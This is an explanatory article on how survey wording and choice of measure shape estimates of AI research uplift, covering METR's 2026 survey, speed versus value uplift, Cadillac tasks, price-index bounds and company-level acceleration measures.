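# How question framing shapes expert estimates of AI research uplift

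## What AI research uplift is and why wording changes the answer

AI research uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise the output of people who develop AI systems. An uplift of 2x means that a researcher or team gets twice as much done with the tools as without them. Most estimates come from asking the researchers and engineers themselves, and their answers depend heavily on the question. Between February and April 2026, METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. Their median answer to a question about speed was 3x, while their median answers to three questions about the value of their work were between 1.4x and 2x.

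### What AI research and development consists of

AI research and development (AI R&D) starts from ideas, such as a technique that might improve a model's performance or a guess at why a model behaves as it does. A company cannot test every idea, so someone has to rank them. To test an idea, researchers design an experiment, which involves writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. Running the experiment can be as simple as starting the program, but a large one has to run across many machines, and somebody has to watch for signs of failure and step in. Researchers then analyse the results, which suggest further ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle and points out that AI's role in it can range from suggesting hypotheses to carrying out every stage.

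The work also requires computing power, or compute. Each experiment uses some of a company's limited supply of chips until it finishes. An AI assistant that writes a week's worth of code in an afternoon does not by itself shorten the training run that the code starts.

AI helps with some of these activities far more than with others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. This unevenness limits the overall uplift. If a researcher spends half the week on code and AI makes only the coding five times faster, the old week's work takes 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 of a week, an uplift of about 1.7x. Anthropic ran into the same limit as an organisation when staff were pushing through much more code and human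 code review became a bottleneck.

Output counts are therefore a poor measure of uplift. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer research uplift from the amount of code. Kwa argued that if each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply an uplift from coding agents above 2x. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

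The phrase "2x more productive" could mean that a researcher finishes a fixed list of tasks in half the time, or that a month's work is worth twice as much to the company when the researcher is free to choose different tasks. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported around 4x as much output with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, objected that outsiders could not tell what the number meant. On one reading, Anthropic would be equally content with its present AI assistance or with no AI and a technical staff that worked four times as fast. The post estimated the real figure on that reading at about 1.55x, with low confidence. On another reading, the median employee would need four times as long to do this week's tasks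 without AI, which could be true even if the 1.55x estimate is correct.

### Why forecasters and companies want the figure

AI tools that speed up AI research help produce better tools, which may speed it up further. A forecaster who wants to know when AI could take over the research altogether can use current uplift as a sign of how far this process has gone. In the Redwood Research post, a credible 4x uplift in the strong sense, meaning that the whole staff in effect works four times as fast, would move the author's median forecast for automated coding from four years away to about 1.3 years.

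In November 2026, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) updated their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. METR's estimate was of how fast models improve, which is different from the uplift of the staff. Compute and other inputs also drive the pace of improvement, so doubling what researchers get done need not double that pace.

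Companies also tie safety commitments to acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's policy that is reached when the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of AI. Staff surveys have served as evidence about risks of this kind, so their wording has come under scrutiny. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated R&D and found that the survey results in it gave little evidence about the level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the granularity of the questions and the framing of the survey.

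### Three ways to obtain an estimate

A **counterfactual estimate** describes what would have happened if some fact had been different, such as "without AI, this analysis would have taken me two weeks". The respondent has to imagine the two weeks because nobody observed them. In its 2026 survey, METR asked how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. An answer of two months implies an uplift of 2x. Chan and colleagues suggest a version for single tasks: "Approximately how many hours per week do AI tools save you on this task?" Someone who spends ten hours a week on the task and reports saving five would have needed fifteen without AI, an uplift of 1.5x.

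In an **indifference question**, the respondent looks for the point at which two situations are equally good. In Redwood Research's version, everyone at the company could work X times faster but without AI assistance, and the respondent is asked, "For what X would you be indifferent?" An answer of 1.5 means the respondent considers the current tools as useful as having everyone work 1.5 times as fast at everything, including meetings. Other versions weigh the tools against extra staff or salary. The respondent still has to imagine a world without AI, but judges the tools' overall value instead of adding up hours task by task.

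**Task timing.** Researchers can also give people real tasks, randomly assign the tools each person may use, and measure how long the work takes or how far it gets. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes such a pilot. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). Some used the AI model Fable 5 and others used the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the other group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8x. Because that figure compares two AI models, estimating the whole uplift would require a group that worked without AI.

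### Two reasons why answers differ

Suppose two surveys of the same staff produce uplift estimates of 3x and 1.5x. Both estimates can be right if the surveyors asked about different quantities. But if they asked about the same quantity and the wording changed the answers, at least one is wrong.

One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine a respondent who knows all the facts and makes no mistakes. If that person would still give different numbers, the questions are about different quantities.

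Even a perfectly informed person can give different answers to questions about speed and value, as an example from METR shows. An academic with a 40-hour week spends four hours building a small website with AI, and the site would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI does nothing for the other 36 hours, the same week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, so the speed uplift is 156 / 40 = 3.9x. But the academic would probably never have spent three working weeks on the site, and it adds little to the value of the research. A perfectly informed academic would answer 3.9x to the speed question and perhaps 1.1x to the value question.

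The website is a case of task substitution, the shift of working time towards tasks that AI has made faster. METR (2026) showed in an earlier note why, if people choose their tasks sensibly, the speed figure for their present tasks should be at least as high as the value figure. The gap between 3x and 1.4x–2x in the survey was therefore in the expected direction, and is not by itself evidence that anyone answered badly.

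A framing effect occurs when people respond differently to two descriptions of the same facts. In the textbook example, an operation with a 90% survival rate sounds better than one with a 10% death rate, although both descriptions fit the same operation and a perfectly informed respondent would treat them alike.

The METR survey probably contains another case of this, among its three questions about value. Alongside the question about months, respondents were asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should have produced roughly half as much value in one month without it. METR designed the two questions so that one answer would be approximately the reciprocal of the other, but it found a "meaningful discrepancy". Some of the discrepancy may be legitimate, because the value of work need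 not grow in proportion to the time spent on it. But METR had not expected it, and the wording is the most likely source.

Similar answers to different questions can mislead too. METR also asked how many equally skilled copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. This number should be higher than the number of months, because several people have to coordinate and one person working longer does not, but it was not clearly higher. Respondents may have formed a general impression of how much AI helps them and given it as the answer to each question. METR was also surprised that the gap between speed and value was not wider, and its sense is that respondents commonly think in terms of speed. If some of them did so when answering the value questions, the value figures are too high and the gap understates the real difference.

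A single survey question can have both problems. In its poll, Anthropic asked staff about their output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless, which ought to exclude work they took up only because AI made it easy. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may have had their present tasks in mind, including that extra work. If so, they gave a fair answer to a different question. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower than 4x, partly because many respondents may not have thought through the subtleties of the definition.

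The two problems need different fixes. If estimates differ because they measure different quantities, the person using them has to decide which quantity they need, then find that figure or convert to it. Averaging a speed uplift of 3x with a value uplift of 1.5x gives a number that measures neither. If the difference is a framing effect, the survey designer needs to ask the question in several ways, find out which wording respondents understand as intended, and compare their answers with some measurement.

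Measurement matters because people can also be wrong in the same direction under every wording, and comparing their answers to different survey questions would not reveal an error the answers share. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, recall that in METR's early-2025 trial experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to finish tasks with AI tools. The developers had believed the tools sped them up, and overestimated the effect by some 40 percentage points.

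Timing tasks does not settle which quantity matters, though. In a later METR trial, some developers said that with AI agents they attempted different types of tasks, ones that suited the agents' strengths (METR, 2026). Timing can show exactly how much faster those tasks go without showing how much more valuable the developers' work is.

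## Deciding which uplift to measure

An uplift estimate compares work with AI to work without it, but people change what they work on once they have AI, so anyone making an estimate has to choose which tasks to compare. In May 2026, METR separated three measures. Its "old tasks" are the tasks in a typical day before AI was available, such as an average workday in 2021. Its "new tasks" are the tasks in a typical day now, including any that people still do without AI.

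- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks took without AI, divided by the time they would take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks, or speed uplift, is the time the new tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Value uplift is the value of the work people produce with AI, divided by the value they produced without it, when they are free to choose their tasks in both cases.

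Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to METR's note, express these measures as ratios. Suppose a task takes *t* hours without AI and *a* hours with it, and a person did it *x* times a week before AI and does it *y* times a week now. Adding up over all tasks:

Uplift on old tasks = Σ*tx* / Σ*ax*

Uplift on new tasks = Σ*ty* / Σ*ay*

Value uplift = V(*y*) / V(*x*)

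V is the value of the week's work, which could be profit or the number of papers produced. Σ*tx* is the length of the old working week and Σ*ay* is the length of the present one, so both are easy to measure. The other two sums describe weeks that never happened. To estimate Σ*ax*, a researcher can give people old tasks and let them use AI. Σ*ty* is harder to estimate because it includes work that nobody would do by hand. Questions about how long last week's work would have taken without AI are meant to estimate Σ*ty*, and so is the "time savings factor" that METR (2026) calculated from its staff's sessions with coding agents.

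### A worked example

In METR's example, a software engineer without AI spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity, so a day now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

With AI, the old day's work would take 4 + 2 = 6 hours. Uplift on old tasks is therefore 8 / 6 = 1.33x, or +33%. Without AI, the new day's work would take 4 + 8 = 12 hours, so uplift on new tasks is 12 / 8 = 1.5x, or +50%.

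Value uplift depends on what documents and pull requests are worth in combination. METR sets the value of a day at the square root of the number of documents multiplied by the number of pull requests, so a day that produces only one of the two is worth nothing. Splitting the day evenly is always best under this formula, so the engineer's hours did not change. The value of a day rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, an increase of 41%.

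Value uplift lies between the other two because the engineer chose a sensible mix of tasks on both days. With AI, the engineer could have finished the old day's work in six hours and spent the other two on the same mix. That would have produced 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests, worth 5.33, or 33% more than before. The engineer picked a different mix because it was worth even more, so value uplift cannot be lower than uplift on old tasks.

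Before AI, the new day's work would have taken the engineer 12 hours, so in eight hours the engineer could have done two-thirds of it, or 2.67 documents and 5.33 pull requests, worth 3.77. The engineer instead chose to do four of each, worth 4. The old day was therefore worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one, so the new one is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the old one. This means value uplift cannot be higher than uplift on new tasks.

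METR's second version has a bigger speed-up. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes an hour either way. The engineer used to write four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day, and now writes four of each.

- The old day's work would take 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 hours with AI, so uplift on old tasks is 8 / 4.8 = 1.67x (+67%).
- The value of a day rises from √(4 × 0.8) = 1.79 to √(4 × 4) = 4, so value uplift is 2.24x (+124%).
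- The new day's work would take 4 + 20 = 24 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 24 / 8 = 3x (+200%).

The range widens quickly as the speed-up grows. The last row below applies the same calculation to a 30-fold speed-up, as in the earlier example of the academic's website.

| Speed-up on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Value uplift | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.5x |
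| 5x | 1.67x | 2.24x | 3x |
| 30x | 1.94x | 5.48x | 15.5x |

Uplift on old tasks can never reach 2x in this example, because half of the old day was spent on documents, which AI does not help with, but uplift on new tasks has no such limit. A survey's choice of measure mattered little when AI made modest differences to a few tasks. With current coding agents, that choice can change the answer severalfold.

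### The link to price indices

Economists faced the same problem in measuring the cost of living. If beef doubles in price, shoppers buy more chicken. A Laspeyres index compares the cost of last year's shopping basket at last year's prices and at today's. It ignores the switch to chicken, so it overstates how much worse off shoppers are. A Paasche index makes the same comparison for today's basket, which already has less beef, so it understates the loss. The true index measures the change in the cost of maintaining the same standard of living. METR credits A. A. Konüs with showing in 1924 that the true index lies between the other two.

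In the uplift version, tasks are the goods, hours are the prices and the working day is the budget. AI reduces the hours tasks take, so each uplift is one divided by the matching price index. In METR's first example, the Laspeyres index is 6 / 8 = 0.75, the Konüs index is 0.71 and the Paasche index is 8 / 12 = 0.67. The corresponding uplifts are 1.33x, 1.41x and 1.5x, respectively.

An analyst who knows both task-based figures has a range for value uplift without having to estimate what a document or a pull request is worth.

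### When the order can fail

The argument depends on people dividing their time to produce the most value and knowing how much AI speeds up each task. Suppose the engineer believes that AI halves the time for a pull request, when a pull request actually takes an hour and a quarter with AI and an hour without it. The engineer cuts documents from four to two and completes 4.8 pull requests in the remaining six hours. Uplift on old tasks is now 8 / 9 = 0.89x, uplift on new tasks is 6.8 / 8 = 0.85x, and value uplift is √(2 × 4.8) / 4 = 0.77x. Value uplift is now below both of the other measures instead of between them, and uplift on new tasks is lower than uplift on old tasks instead of higher. The mistake is realistic, since developers in METR's early-2025 trial also thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

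METR gives other reasons the order could reverse in practice. People may spend time on AI tools now because they expect to get better at using them, and it is very difficult to incentivise people to maximise their productivity. Kwa adds that writing code with AI is often more fun than it used to be, and that convenience and company policy also affect how researchers spend their time.

These problems probably make the lower limit less reliable than the upper one. Uplift on old tasks is a safe lower limit only if people choose tasks well now that they have AI, while uplift on new tasks is a safe upper limit only if they chose well before they had it. People had years to learn how to spend a day without AI, whereas the tools now change every few months. Someone who reports a 3x speed uplift could have a value uplift below their uplift on old tasks if they now choose tasks poorly.

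The formal proof also assumes that doing twice as much of every task is worth twice as much. According to the Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, the philosopher Toby Ord criticised METR's assumptions about value. METR's economists acknowledged the simplification but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

This reply is easy to check for the upper limit. Cunningham and Whitfill have a second definition of value uplift, for cases where people can rank two weeks' work but cannot put a number on either. It divides the time needed without AI to produce something as good as the present week's work by the time needed with AI. One way to produce something as good is to do the same tasks without AI, so the quickest way cannot take longer. This ratio therefore stays at or below uplift on new tasks, whether or not value grows in proportion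 to work. Uplift on old tasks, however, is a lower limit only for a different figure, which compares the time needed with and without AI to match the *old* week's work.

Dividing work into tasks is also difficult, and METR knows of no standard way to do it. Suppose an analyst counts all translation as one task and finds that a chatbot translates the paragraphs people give it five times faster. A translator's old work as a whole may not speed up that much, because people may have picked the paragraphs that suit the chatbot. The analyst would then miss the task substitution within the category. The Windfall Trust was not convinced by this example because chatbots can do translation from start to finish. The objection is fair for translation but weaker for AI research, where a category such as "analysing results" can cover anything from drawing a chart to working out why a training run failed.

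### Cadillac tasks

METR uses "Cadillac task" for a low-value task that a person does only because AI has made it quick. The name comes from *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), which compares AI to making a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota, rather than lowering the price of every car. A Toyota owner who switches to a Cadillac is better off, but by less than the old difference in price.

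Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build personal apps once the model Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Earlier tools had already reduced the effort of building an app, but not enough to make it worthwhile. An app that would have taken months now takes minutes. He had built almost no personal software before, which is evidence that the apps were worth little relative to the effort they used to take, even though the change feels like an enormous gain in productivity.

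Cadillac tasks turn up in AI research too. Kwa lists some from METR: a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, a web interface for watching long agent runs, and redoing a project's entire statistical method as a single sanity check. At Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years, and Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise. The fixes were useful, but counting them as four years of output overstates their value, because nobody had been willing to spend four years of an engineer's time on them.

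People's choices limit what such a task can be worth. The academic who spent four hours on a website presumably thought it worth at least four hours of ordinary work, but less than the 120 hours it would have taken by hand. Measuring uplift on new tasks values the website at the full 120 hours.

Kwa uses the lower end of this range. Most METR staff get a speed-up of less than 25x on barely useful code, so this code should be worth at least 1/25, or 4%, of ordinary code that takes as long to write by hand. This lower bound is weak, since it is consistent with a researcher having a speed uplift of 4x or 5x while producing work worth only slightly more than before.

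In a series of similar tasks, each task is worth less than the one before. The first personal app might be worth weeks of work, and the twentieth hardly worth the minutes it takes. Cunningham and Whitfill represent this with a demand curve, which shows how many apps a person would build depending on how long each one takes. The true gain is the area under the curve between the old time per app and the new one. Uplift on new tasks replaces that area with a rectangle, as if every app saved the person the full time needed to build it by hand. If the person built no apps before AI, the rectangle can overstate the gain by any factor.

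Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers report being 2–10 times more productive while national productivity grows only modestly. The Windfall Trust finds this explanation more compelling than measurement error or slow adoption of the tools. Neither has measured how much working time goes into Cadillac tasks, so the share of the gap these tasks explain is unknown.

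To look for tasks people would not have done without AI, a survey can ask which of last week's tasks they would have done anyway. An experiment can rule out such tasks by fixing the task in advance, as METR did in its pilot with the fine-tuning script.

### Working out value from time shares

If an analyst knows how people's hours have shifted, it is sometimes possible to calculate value uplift. In the same January 2026 draft, Cunningham takes a person who spends a share *s* of their time on tasks that AI makes β times faster. If *s* is the share before AI, and people divide their time sensibly, then

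Value uplift = ((1 − *s*) + *s*β^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1))

ε is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily the person shifts effort towards tasks that have become faster. At ε = 0, the person needs the tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so a speed-up on one task frees time for the others. At ε = 1, the share of time spent on each task stays the same, as in METR's example. (The formula is undefined at exactly 1, but approaches β^*s*.) Above 1, the faster task takes up a growing share of the person's time.

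Cunningham's figures for a fivefold speed-up on 10% of a person's time show how much depends on when the analyst measures the 10%.

| How the tasks relate | Gain if the share was 10% before AI | Gain if the share is 10% now |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions (ε = 0) | 8.7% | 40% |
| Constant time shares (ε = 1) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Substitutes (ε = 2) | 40% | 8.7% |

The two columns run in opposite directions because tasks that take 10% of the week today could have taken much more or much less of it before AI. With fixed proportions, they used to take about 36%, so AI has freed a great deal of time. If the tasks are substitutes, they used to take about 2%, and most of the present 10% is work the person didn't think was worth doing before.

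Everyone in the right-hand column has the same uplift on new tasks, 1.4x. Without AI, 90% of their present week's work would take as long as it does now and the other 10% would take five times as long, for a total of 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 times as long. A survey that asks only how long the present work would have taken without AI therefore can't distinguish a value uplift of 1.4x from one of 1.09x. Asking about time shares before and after AI would help, because researchers can infer ε from the change in the share.

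Cunningham guesses that AI mostly produces substitutes. He says it lets him complete 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but that this work is largely on things he would not otherwise spend time on, such as fact checking and literature reviews. In his hypothetical example, he spends five minutes a day on literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand, so uplift on new tasks is about 2x. If he had always spent five minutes a day on the reviews and they used to be much worse, constant time shares apply and the formula gives a value uplift of only about 1.05x.

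Kwa applied a model of the same kind to the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. If researchers spent half their time on code before AI, and still do, uplift is √8 = 2.83x. The estimate stays between 2.75x and 2.91x as ε goes from 0.5 to 2. At ε = 0.5, AI must have made coding about 23 times faster, and researchers now spend most of their time on other things. At ε = 2, coding is 4.8 times faster, and the rest of the increase in code comes from more hours of coding.

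The estimate is more sensitive to how much a line of code is worth. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, based on ten developers and with a wide margin of error. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, and AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to 1.84–2.08x.

A single elasticity may also be wrong for very large speed-ups. Cunningham gives the example of a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. A household that never bought gold seems to gain nothing. But if it starts spending 1% of its income on things made of gold, its income seems to have doubled, because those things would have cost its entire income at the old price. At today's price nobody substitutes gold for steel, and nobody could predict from a study of today's shoppers that they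 would start to. Survey data collected when AI made coding twice as fast may be just as poor a guide to what researchers do when it becomes 30 times as fast.

### From one person to a whole company

Adding up individual answers does not give the uplift of a company, because its staff share computing power, wait for one another and sometimes duplicate one another's work. Redwood Research lists four quantities that people might mean by a company's "productivity uplift":

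- *Serial labour acceleration.* This is the X in Redwood Research's indifference question: how many times as fast everyone would have to work, with no AI or only the AI systems of 2020, for the company to be as productive as it is now.
- *Parallel labour acceleration.* This is how many times as many people the company would need, again without AI, to be as productive as it is now. The newcomers have a similar range of skills to the present staff and know the company equally well.
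- *Current work acceleration.* This is how much longer the company would have taken to do all of last week's work without AI.
- *Fraction of work done by AI.* One version is the percentage of lines of code that AI writes.

Serial labour acceleration is close to value uplift for the company as a whole. Working X times as fast is like having X times as many working hours each week, so estimating it means asking how many hours the staff would need without AI to be equally useful. The company can spend those hours on any tasks, and Cadillac tasks count only for their value. Current work acceleration is the company's uplift on new tasks. It holds last week's work fixed, including Cadillac tasks, so it will normally be higher.

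### Why ten times the staff is worth less than ten times the speed

A researcher working at ten times normal speed can run ten projects one after another and use the results of the first four to plan the fifth. Ten researchers at normal speed have to start all ten projects at once or wait for each other's results. They also have to divide up the work and explain it to one another.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives a further reason. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but a second research team adds no new algorithm if it finds the same one as the first. Some research steps must also happen in sequence. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making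 and testing improvements.

One way to express this penalty is to model the speedup as the headcount multiple raised to a power below one. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use a power of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. Ten times the staff gives about five times the speed at a power of 0.7 and about twice the speed at 0.3. Greenblatt and Lifland chose these values for a thought experiment and deliberately made the penalty severe, so the values illustrate the effect rather than measure it. Trammell doubts that any fixed power holds for very large increases, because today's tools limit how many researchers a project can usefully absorb.

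The parallel figure is higher than the serial one for the same AI assistance. Redwood Research's guess of 1.55x for Anthropic's serial labour acceleration would correspond to about 1.9 times the headcount at a power of 0.7 and 4.3 times at 0.3. Two employees could agree about how useful AI is and still report 1.55x and 4x if one thought of speed and the other of extra colleagues.

### Why 90% of the work is not 10x

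If AI does 90% of the work, people achieve ten times as much only if all the work was already worth doing before AI and the AI's part takes no human time. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day and still does, while AI adds 900 lines that are each worth a tenth as much. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the value of the day's output has gone from 100 to 190, an uplift of 1.9x. Time spent instructing the AI and checking its code would lower this further, and coding is only part of the job.

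Redwood Research made this argument in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing that much of the code, mainly because AI lets people easily generate a lot of very low-value code. It also noted that nobody knows how to convert the share of code written by AI into a speed-up.

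The percentage depends on what is counted. Redwood Research estimated that AI's share of Anthropic's merged code at the time was about 50%, and thought it would be nearer 90% if it included scripts that people run once and discard. A broader index also depends on what is counted. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking the share of AI R&D that AI performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results for August. Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI R&D work, and did none of it with full autonomy. The share was over 90% when it included all work on which Claude at least collaborated. Each of these percentages can show how the human role is changing from month to month, but none is a multiplier.

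### Matching the quantity to the decision

The table below also includes the overall progress multiplier, the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This multiplier is the figure to compare with the Anthropic threshold that Cotra describes. The threshold's baseline is the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much to the research.

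| Quantity | Question that asks for it | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | How long would a typical week's work from before AI take you with today's tools? | How many people a fixed workload needs; a cautious lower limit for value uplift |
| Uplift on new tasks | How long would last week's work have taken you without AI? | How far a person's current plans would slip if the tools failed; an upper limit for value uplift |
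| Value uplift | If you could choose your tasks freely, how much less valuable would your work be without AI? | Whether the tools are worth their cost to a person or team |
| Serial labour acceleration | How much faster would everyone have to work, without AI, for the company to be as productive as now? | Forecasts of automated AI R&D |
| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times more staff, without AI, would make the company as productive as now? | Whether to spend money on AI or on hiring |
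| Current work acceleration | How much longer would the company have taken to do last week's work without AI? | How far the company's schedule depends on AI |
| Fraction of work done by AI | What share of a defined type of work does AI carry out or lead? | Where people still need to review, direct or take over |
| Overall progress multiplier | How much faster are AI models improving because of AI assistance? | Whether a company has reached a safety threshold based on the pace of progress |

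## Asking what the work would have taken without AI

The most direct way to estimate uplift is to ask people how their work would have gone without AI. Survey designers have mostly asked about speed. Chan and colleagues, for example, suggest that AI companies ask staff, "What percentage speed-up do you experience when using AI tools for this task?" Even an accurate answer doesn't show whether the task was worth doing. In its survey of February to April 2026, METR asked the same people one question about speed and three about value. This makes the survey a useful test of wording, because differences between the answers can't come from differences between the people.

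### Who took part

METR collected 359 responses and removed 10 for poor quality. The remaining 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years, using AI to program for 19 months and using coding agents for seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

METR used a convenience sample, surveying people it could easily reach instead of drawing them at random from a defined population. It found them on GitHub, in university and conference directories, on X, and among its own staff and their professional contacts. About 70% were paid, with an average payment of $200.

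About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, though the rate was far higher among its staff and their contacts. People who finish a long survey about AI may have thought about the subject more than most, or have unusual views on it, so the medians may not represent technical workers in general. The comparison between wordings is more reliable because the same people answered all four questions.

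### The four questions

METR defined value broadly, as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The table shows what respondents had to estimate.

| Question | What respondents estimated | Answer that implies 2x |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How long the tasks they did with AI would have taken without it | Twice as long |
| Months | How many months they would have needed without AI "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month" | Two months |
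| Copies | How many people with the same skills and knowledge, but without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them | Two people |
| Fraction | What fraction of the value they would have produced without AI | One half |

Only the speed question keeps the tasks the same. The months question varies the time needed to produce work of the same value, the fraction question varies the value produced in a fixed time, and the copies question varies the number of people.

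### What people answered

Respondents gave median estimates of 3x for speed and 1.4x–2x for value. For one of the value questions, they also gave estimates for March 2025 and March 2027. The medians for that question were 1.3x for 2025, 2x for 2026 and 2.5x for 2027.

Respondents expected their uplift to grow by 25% in the next year, down from the roughly 54% they reported for the past year. At the earlier rate, it would reach about 3.1x by March 2027. They may have been cautious about the future or remembered their past uplift as lower than it was. The average respondent had not yet started using coding agents in March 2025, so many were comparing quite different tools.

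METR notes that the 1.3x figure for March 2025 is close to the speedup developers perceived in its trial from that period. They thought AI was making them about 32% faster, but they were actually slower with it. The match suggests that people in both studies held similar beliefs, but it is not evidence that those beliefs were right. METR hopes to survey the same people again and compare their forecasts for 2027 with what they report then.

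### Months and fractions

The choice of average cannot explain why the answers to METR's months and fraction questions did not match. If everyone's two answers had been exact reciprocals, the medians would have been reciprocals too, because the same person would be in the middle of both lists. This does not hold for means. If two people answer 10% and 90%, the mean is 50%, which implies an uplift of 2x, but their individual uplifts are 10x and 1.1x, which average about 5.6x.

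A careful respondent's answers could imply different uplifts if work becomes more or less productive as it goes on. Suppose someone would have produced 70% of last month's value without AI, and would have needed two months to produce all of it. The implied uplifts are 1.4x and 2x, which are the two ends of METR's range. Both answers can be right only if the first month without AI produces 70% of the value and the second produces 30%. Some projects slow down once the easy part is finished, but it's hard to see why most people's work would slow down that much.

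Some respondents may have misread the fraction question. Someone with an uplift of 4x would have produced 25% of the value without AI. If they instead report the share AI contributed, they answer 75%, and the analyst calculates an uplift of 1.3x. The mistake makes no difference at 2x, where both shares are 50%, but it makes large uplifts look small. Nobody knows how many respondents made it. A survey designer can catch it by showing respondents what their answer implies ("so AI makes your work 1.3 times as valuable") and asking whether that is what they meant.

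### Copies of the respondent

The number of copies in METR's results was not clearly higher than the number of months, perhaps because respondents did not think about the effort coordination would take.

Respondents may also have counted differently. The copies replace the respondent, so an answer of one means that AI makes no difference. Someone with an uplift of 2x who counts only the extra colleagues they would need will answer one instead of two, which would be recorded as no uplift. Rounding is another problem, since teams hire whole people. A respondent with an uplift of 1.4x could reasonably answer one or two.

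### The gap between speed and value

METR had expected a wider gap, with many cases like the academic's website, which made up a tenth of the week's work and would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI also doubles the speed of the academic's other work, the speed uplift rises from 3.9x to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8x.

Even a little of this work has a large effect. Someone whose ordinary work goes twice as fast would reach 3x by spending less than an hour and a half of a 40-hour week on projects like the website. If the survey answers are accurate, the typical respondent does very little of it.

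In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), researchers asked developers what AI let them do that they could not do before. Many described doing the same work faster. One said they could do all their current work without AI, but that AI made them quicker.

Alternatively, respondents may have been thinking of speed when they answered the value questions, which would make the value figures too high. The survey's medians fit either explanation, so an analyst needs to know which is right before using the value figures.

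Researchers can ask people how much of last month's work they would have done without AI. METR has a little evidence of this kind from its study of coding-agent sessions, in which one staff member reviewed eight of their own pull requests. About three and a half of them were work the person would not have done without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand. A question about speed would have greatly overstated the value of AI in this person's coding. But this evidence comes from only one person, at an organisation whose staff think about this problem more than most people do.

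### What the consistency checks can show

METR reports that answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated, and that only 3% of respondents gave answers bad enough to remove. About a third gave answers with no problems.

The 3% is only limited reassurance, because the filter was lenient. METR gave each response points for signs of poor quality and removed it if the total was above five. If someone's answers to the months, copies and fraction questions implied uplifts of 8x, 30x and 2x, the gap between 8x and 30x would add one point, and the gaps between 2x and each of the other two would add two points each. The total would be five, so the response would stay in unless it had some other fault. The most common fault, which was unrelated to uplift, was dividing working time into shares that added up to at least 150%.

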